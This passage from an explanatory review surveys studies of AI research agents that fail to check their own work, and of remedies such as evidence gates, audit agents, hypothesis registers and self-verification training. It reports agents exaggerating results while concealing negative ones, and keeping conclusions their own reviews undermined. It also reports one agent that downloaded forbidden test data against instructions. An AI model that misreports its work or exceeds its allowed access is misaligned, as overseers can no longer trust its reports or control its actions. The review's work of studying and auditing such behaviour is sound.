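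Ríos-García and colleagues tested whether the agents only lacked a good example to follow. They inserted part of an earlier run, including the tool calls, their results and the reasoning, into the agent's conversation history before it began. In workflow tasks such as training a model to predict properties, one or two steps from a successful run were enough to raise performance above the usual level. In ion identification, planning a synthesis and working out molecular structures from spectra, performance improved only when the agent received all but the last one or two steps.

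By that point, the inserted trace contains most of the evidence and nearly the whole solution. Seeing the start of a successful inquiry evidently wasn't enough for these agents to complete one. Ríos-García and colleagues add that the faulty reasoning patterns persisted even with nearly complete traces. Success is an indirect measure of checking, though, because an agent can also fail for lack of chemical knowledge. The researchers found that two of the three models effectively lacked the knowledge needed for some of these tasks.

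The models are also old by current standards, so the rates may be quite different for the systems researchers use now. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and isn't a reasoning model, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS 120B date from 2025. Sonnet 4.5 also labelled the traces, including its own.

### Faults that agents did report

Agents sometimes point out problems that nobody asked about. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a system in which agents running on Claude Sonnet 5.5 search for better solutions to problems that a program can check. Two agents reported that a checking program Ganesan had supplied crashed because it still contained unfilled placeholders, and said they had worked around the fault. Another found that one of his routines produced invalid numbers at a point that the best known solution passes through. Agents also disclosed a loophole in a scoring rule when he asked them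 about risks for reviewers.

Training on code often produces crashes and invalid numbers, so these reports fit the hypothesis that models' checking stays limited to the kinds of problems that automatic checkers flag. One case fits less well, in which an agent noticed that two files in a benchmark were identical. Identical files cause no error message, and noticing them is close to what an agent would have to do to find the leak in the image-classifier example.

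In three runs of the system without human involvement after launch, agents chose a problem, wrote the checking program and searched for a better solution. In all three final reports, the system acknowledged that it had only matched the existing record. In the first run, an agent assigned to audit the task found that the supposed record, a code with 215 words, was out of date because a public list already contained one with 223. Ganesan writes that without this audit, the system would have reported a false discovery.

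In another of these runs, every check missed an error in the score. The task was to find a sorting network (a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts 31 numbers in order) with fewer comparisons than the record of 180. The agent that set up the task entered the ends of the scoring range in the wrong order, which reversed the scores.

| Comparisons in the network | Intended score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
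| 186 (a standard design) | 0 | 1 |
| 180 (the record) | 0.545 | 0.455 |
| 179 (a new record) | 0.636 | 0.364 |
| 175 | 1 | 0 |

The automatic checks confirmed that the program accepted valid networks, rejected invalid ones and counted comparisons correctly. None of them tested whether a better network received a higher score. The auditing agent calculated the record's score as 0.545, assuming the range was the right way round. The agent that wrote the final report noticed this didn't match the actual score of 0.4545 but didn't find the cause. No agent found a network with 179 comparisons. If one had, the system would have treated it as a worse result and left it out of the report.

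Ganesan built and operated the system himself and did not search the traces systematically, so these cases can't show how often agents report the faults they come across. All the problems also had answers that a program could check. The cases do show that current agents can volunteer bad news about their tools, tasks and results.

### Why these records can't isolate the effect of RLVR

None of these studies compares the same model before and after RLVR. The models had also gone through pre-training and usually other kinds of training, and several of those stages could produce the same behaviour. Published papers often put a confident result in the abstract and a serious limitation near the end, and pre-training alone could have taught a model to do the same. The instructions may also contribute, since an agent that has to write its review after its conclusion may treat them as separate texts.

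Apparent-success-seeking is another possible motive, and it fits some of the evidence. The judge in Fei and colleagues' study found exaggerated claims with concealed negative results in 78.1% of runs. But an agent that mainly sought to look successful would have little reason to call its own headline uninterpretable in the same document. Both motives could be present in different runs, and we can't distinguish them by labeling finished records. That would require an intervention, such as changing what the agent believes about its grader.

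Comparing the three models that Ríos-García and colleagues studied can't isolate the effect of reasoning training, because the models also differ in age, size and training data. The models' traces had a similar structure, although stronger models produced more hypotheses and gathered more evidence. At face value, this suggests that reasoning training had not given the two newer models a distinctly more scientific way of working than GPT-4o's.

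It is uncertain even whether the failures come from the models or their harnesses. Fei and colleagues attribute them to the models because the same failures recur in all eight combinations of model and harness. But each model ran in only one harness, and six of the eight ran in Claude Code, so the design can't separate the two effects. Ríos-García and colleagues ran every model in both of their harnesses and found that performance depended far more on the model. That supports looking for the cause in the model, but not in any particular stage of its training.

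The studies also lack a human comparison. Fei and colleagues contrast their agents with a researcher who fixes a broken baseline before publishing, but they didn't test people on the same tasks under the same limits or have the judge assess human work. Human researchers also publish conclusions that their own limitations sections undermine. Without a human rate, it is hard to tell how much of the 82.5% is specific to AI agents.

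Fei and colleagues and Lee and colleagues released their runs, so other researchers can re-examine some of this evidence by having a different judge label the same runs or by counting the flaws that agents repaired. Releasing runs is not yet standard practice. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83% had public code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

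## Attempts to make checking affect the result

Repairing a faulty check can reveal why it failed. Suppose an agent keeps a conclusion that its own review has undermined, as the judge found in 82.5% of the runs that Fei and colleagues studied. The developer then requires the agent to deal with every flaw it listed before submitting its report. If the same model now fixes those flaws and corrects its claim, it already had the ability but lacked either the habit of fixing flaws or a consequence for leaving them in place. If it still submits an unsound result, it may lack the ability.

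This inference needs a fair comparison, because a repair often brings extra attempts, tools or advice that could improve the result on their own. The effect of advice about where to look is the hardest to interpret, since such advice does part of the checking for the model. Ríos-García and colleagues gave their agents partial runs, which had this problem on the tasks where only a nearly complete solution helped.

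### Blocking claims that have no records

The simplest fix leaves the agent's reasoning unchanged and uses a program to block any claim it can't find supporting records for. In *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)*, Chen (2025) compared three versions of a research system on the same eight small machine learning tasks. All three ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. One version had only prompts telling the model to reflect on and criticise its work. It claimed success on all eight tasks, but none of the claims had records that a program could verify.

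The full system added two gates. Before any code runs, the agent must write a contract that names the run, the files it will produce and the metrics with their permitted ranges. An approval gate rejects contracts that contain placeholders such as "TBD". Afterwards, a verification gate queries MLflow, a program that logs experiments, to confirm that the run finished and saved the promised files. It checks metric values only if the contract requires it. With both gates, seven tasks passed and the approval gate blocked the eighth.

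The same model could therefore produce proper records when the system required them. But logging to MLflow was optional in the version without gates, so the agent may have done some of the work without recording it where the program checked. Chen also ran each version only once, arguing that one run is enough because a record either exists or doesn't, but whether an agent leaves a record can vary from run to run.

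The third version had only the verification gate. Chen counts two of its eight tasks as false claims, but both had failed the gate, so it would have kept those claims out of the report. Adding the approval gate mostly reduced wasted runs. In one of the two tasks, the agent's contract had promised eight metrics, but its code logged five. With the approval gate, the agent cut the contract to five metrics and passed. Its claim then matched the record, but it still hadn't measured the other three.

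Neither gate tests whether a result is sound. The leaky image classifier would pass both, because its run finished, its files exist and 95.0% is within any reasonable range.

### Comparing the report with the record

An auditor can compare an agent's claims with what the agent did. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that saves every query, piece of code and result in a structured history, which separate audit agents can search. To test the audits, the researchers took 50 claims from each of three final reports, written by DiscoveryAgent, another autonomous research system called Kosmos, and a general coding agent. All three agents had worked on the same task, classifying variable stars from changes in their brightness. The researchers altered 25 of each agent's claims to make the results look better, and repeated this step with five different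 selections of claims. The auditor had to label every claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain.

They scored the auditors with F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

GPT-5.6-Sol averaged 0.965 on DiscoveryAgent's history, which is about what an auditor would score (0.96) by finding 24 of the 25 altered claims and wrongly flagging one genuine claim. It scored lower on the other two agents' files. With only the reports to read, it scored between 0.135 and 0.315. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67, so it must have left most of the altered claims unflagged. That may have been reasonable caution, since "uncertain" is often the right verdict on a number whose source the auditor can't see, but that verdict earned no credit.

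Most of the reported misses came from evidence that was hard to find. The Kosmos report gave the share of stars with data in one colour band as 58.7% instead of 44.3%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the true value was in a separate file referenced in the relevant summary. In the coding agent's report, the researchers had removed a warning that the agent had used the same validation data to choose its model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed this omission, for which the evidence was scattered across separate experiments. Of the published misses, this one is closest to a flaw in the experiment itself.

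The other alterations also misreported the research without changing how the agent did it. A report that accurately gave 95.0% for the leaky classifier would still count as supported. The test therefore shows that current models can compare a report with its records when asked, as Fei and colleagues believed.

One audit did expose a real leak. In a task on predicting the effects of protein mutations, DiscoveryAgent had downloaded test data despite instructions to avoid it. An audit agent traced some cached predictions to the download and identified the round when it happened. The researchers restored an earlier state of the project, blocked access to the data and reran the later rounds. The audit changed the result here, but people decided to act on it.

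Queen and colleagues also asked eight people to find errors in a paper that contained 36 planted ones. The four who had an audit agent found an average of 3.5 of them in an hour, about a tenth of the total, and the four who had only the paper and the code found an average of 0.25. The second group couldn't use any AI tools, so the comparison doesn't show how much the structured history contributed.

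### Making the agent update its beliefs

An agent can report its results accurately and still ignore what they imply. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) tried to prevent this with the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, which makes an agent keep a register of its hypotheses. The paper tested the protocol on open-ended materials science research, in which an agent running on GPT-5.5 had to find which crystal structures a fixed model of atomic energies favours across a family of compounds and explain the pattern.

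The agent gives each new hypothesis a probability. It can change that probability only by attaching evidence, and it has to certify that any attached computation or analysis is trustworthy. The software lets it mark a hypothesis as supported only at a probability of 0.8 or more, and as refuted only at 0.2 or less. The agent can shelve a hypothesis it can't test further if it gives a reason.

A planning agent used for comparison had the same model, goal and computational tools but no register. Over three runs, it spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. The agent using the protocol made an update after new evidence 78% of the time. In one case, it gave a textbook explanation a probability of 0.50 and lowered it to 0.14 after testing. It then refined the explanation, gave the new version an initial probability of 0.58, and refuted that version too.

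Part of this contrast comes from how the researchers counted updates. With the protocol, the software recorded an update whenever attached evidence changed a probability. The planning agent had no such tool, so a language model had to find updates in the agent's free text, and the agent could have revised a belief without writing it down. The comparison also covers only the steps the agents took, not whether their conclusions were right. The protocol agent did test its final rules by predicting the structures of compounds it hadn't yet examined, a check it could have failed.

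It is less clear how severely the agent tested ideas it already believed. Every hypothesis that started with a probability above 0.7 ended up supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi point out that the agent may have given high probabilities only to good hypotheses, or may not have tested them hard enough. If the probabilities were accurate, some of these hypotheses should have failed. For example, ten independent hypotheses at 0.8 would all be true only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). Hypotheses the agent made by merging earlier ones started at an average of 0.81, already above the threshold for support.

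The agent both sets the probabilities and certifies the evidence, so it could complete every required step without being careful. Outside checks are rare in such systems. Ding and colleagues found nine research systems that act on their own results in a closed loop, and only one, which predates language-model agents, had external validation inside the loop.

The protocol worked less well with weaker models. GPT-5.4-mini left an average of 36% of its hypotheses unresolved. In one of its three runs, GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and ran computations, but never attached the results to any of the hypotheses. Every model had the same rules and tools, so the difference points to a lack of ability in the weaker ones.

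### Checking what several attempts agree on

The protocol leaves the agent to choose its own tests. *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the model more help choosing tests by having it compare ten attempts at the same task. The model that made the attempts also checks them, using the source files but no reference answers or grading criteria.

In the paper's worked example, the task is to report a company's revenue for 2025. Two attempts give 100 million from a draft report, a third gives 120 million from the final report, and all three give the amount in dollars. One copy of the model examines the disagreement and finds that the final report replaced the draft. A second copy looks for errors shared by all three attempts and finds in the source file that the currency is the euro. A third copy reviews both sets of findings, picks the best attempt and plans the corrections.

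The second copy is necessary because agreement among attempts is weak evidence that a value is right. On one set of professional tasks, when all ten of Claude Opus 4.8's attempts agreed on a value, it was wrong 34% of the time. When the attempts disagreed, at least one had the right value 74% of the time, but the most common value was right only 47% of the time.

The researchers tested the system on five benchmarks of office work and code. The table shows average scores.

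| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority vote among ten attempts | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| Same model with files and tools, choosing and revising | 50.7 | 53.1 |
| VeriHarness, choosing only | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| VeriHarness, choosing and revising | 53.4 | 56.1 |

VeriHarness raised the two models' scores by 6.2 and 6.4 points over a single attempt. Each model gained about 3.5 points, more than half of that improvement, when it had the attempts, the files and the tools but no special procedure. Both models could therefore correct some of their own errors when they had to check their work against the sources.

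The rest of the gain is harder to attribute to a missing habit, because VeriHarness also includes a library of written advice about common errors. One entry is a reminder to check whether a growth rate covers the years in its label. In a separate experiment, Opus 4.8 started with an empty library and wrote its own entries after reading graders' feedback on practice tasks. This raised its scores on new tasks by 11.0 points on one benchmark and 5.7 on another. The model could already carry out these checks but hadn't known which ones to choose. It learned that from the graders' feedback, and an open-ended experiment has no graders.

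Errors common to all the attempts remained the hardest to catch. The copy that checked for them never rejected a claim that every attempt had right, but it missed many errors. In about 70% of the misses, it had checked a correct intermediate result, and the error came in a later step. Choosing among the ten attempts gained 0.6 points when they all gave the same answer and 6.1 points when they differed.

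Zhang and colleagues didn't test VeriHarness on experiments. If ten agents trained the image classifier on the same leaky data, they would all report about 95%, so comparing their results wouldn't reveal the leak. The copy that questions agreement would catch it only if it searched for duplicate images.

### Teaching critique with reference solutions

When a model can't find an error even after it has to look, its developer can try to train the missing skill. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, start from the observation that a model finds errors more easily when it can see a correct solution. They use this to turn the model into its own teacher:

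1. The model attempts a hard problem.
2. A copy that can't see the reference solution, the student, judges the attempt and writes a critique.
3. A copy that can see the reference solution, the teacher, assigns its own probabilities to the words of the critique.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, and a separate reward encourages correct verdicts.

After training, the student criticises the solver's attempt without seeing a reference solution, the solver revises it, and the two repeat this for up to 20 rounds. The researchers used Qwen3-8B for both roles and tested it on mathematics and on SciKnowEval, a set of science questions. The next table shows the percentage of science questions the model got right. "Hard" questions are those the model had answered correctly on fewer than 20% of its earlier attempts, and "hardest" are those it had never answered correctly.

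| Checking | Hardest | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 11.5 |
| By the untrained model | 2.1 | 11.4 |
| By the trained student | 21.0 | 42.4 |

Adding a check did almost nothing until the model had been trained to criticise, which suggests that on these questions it lacked the skill of checking as well as the habit. In mathematics, before that training, the model grew more confident in its solutions with each round while its accuracy stagnated. Rewarding it only for correct verdicts helped little, and ordinary RLVR had also improved its checking only marginally.

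A further test separated judging an attempt from explaining what was wrong with it. The researchers supplied correct verdicts on hard mathematics problems and varied only the critiques. The untrained model's critiques improved the final score by 5.2 points over a message saying only that the solution seemed incorrect, and the trained student's critiques added another 3.2. The untrained model could therefore give useful criticism once it knew a solution was wrong, and much of its difficulty seems to have been in recognising wrong solutions.

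None of these tests involved an experiment, and the method needs reference solutions during training. Wu and Raghunathan leave open whether it would work for open-ended reasoning. Planted flaws might provide the references. For example, a developer could add test images to a training set, show the teacher what had changed, and train the student to find the leak without that information. But the student might learn to find only the kinds of flaw that developers plant.

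### Games and checklists in place of an answer

Some tasks have no reference solution to show a teacher. For these tasks, Wang and colleagues build a game that has a known answer. In their method, reinforcement learning with self-verifiable rewards (RLSVR), they hide a fact from the players and base the rewards on it.

In the version they tested, five players summarise the same document. Four see all of it, while the fifth, the spy, sees a copy with 20% masked. The players then read all five summaries and vote on who the spy is. The software assigned the role, so it knows which votes are right and rewards those voters. It rewards the writers by the votes they receive:

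spy's reward = −β × (votes for the spy − average votes for the others)

The other four split the opposite amount, and those who draw more votes than their teammates get less of it. The constant β sets the weight of the contest between the spy and the others. If β = 1, the spy gets three votes and two of the others get one each, then the others average 0.5 votes and the spy's reward is 0.5 − 3 = −2.5. A writer can therefore earn more with a summary that looks complete. Over 100 games for each of two tasks, the summaries and stories that drew more votes tended to rank lower when GPT-4o judged their quality.

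The researchers tested the game on summaries, stories and mathematics, but not on experiments. Playing it improved the models' work in all three areas, although the published results don't show whether they also became better at finding errors outside the game. But after playing the mathematics version, Qwen3-4B wrote worse summaries and stories than the untrained model, winning about 41% to 46% of comparisons.

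The game would be difficult to adapt to experiments because it assumes that the player with the handicap does worse work, but many experimental flaws make results look better. With leaked test images, the image classifier scores 95.0% instead of 94.3%, so players looking for the weakest report would probably vote for someone else.

Checklist rewards are another substitute for a known answer. A grader, usually a language model, marks an output against a list of criteria, and the marks determine the reward. For an experiment, the criteria might be that no test data appears in the training set and that the baseline was tuned as much as the method it is compared with. In the simplest scheme, a report that meets three of four criteria gets a reward of 0.75. This gives the agent a reason to run those checks, but not to look for flaws that the list omits.

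The reward also depends on the quality of the grader. On creative writing, models trained through Wang and colleagues' game won 56% to 59% of comparisons with checklist-trained models graded by Qwen3.5-27B during training, but only 48% to 49% with those graded by GPT-4o. A model that grades itself risks the "always-yes collapse" described in *Soft-SVeRL*, and the checklist would then reward the appearance of checking.

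### The costs of added checks

Some of these repairs are expensive. Zhang and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on about 26,000 attempts, roughly $4 each. At that rate, ten attempts at one task cost about $40 before any checking begins. In research, where a single attempt may take days, ten attempts could cost far more.

The extra work doesn't always improve the result. When the researchers ran the VeriHarness procedure inside Claude Code, Opus 4.8 scored 42.4 on a benchmark of white-collar work, compared with 42.8 for a single attempt. It kept most of the gain on two other benchmarks. A repair that works in one harness may therefore fail in another with the same model, so a failed repair doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability.

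Stricter checks can also stop good work. Chen's approval gate blocked one task, which the version with only a verification gate had completed. The approval gate had found placeholders in the contract, and Chen counts the block as a success, but the user got no result.

Other checks leave people with more to review. In the study by Queen and colleagues, the people with audit agents reported 33 problems, of which 14 matched planted errors. The other 19 could be real flaws in the paper or false alarms, and someone who knows the subject would have to check each one.
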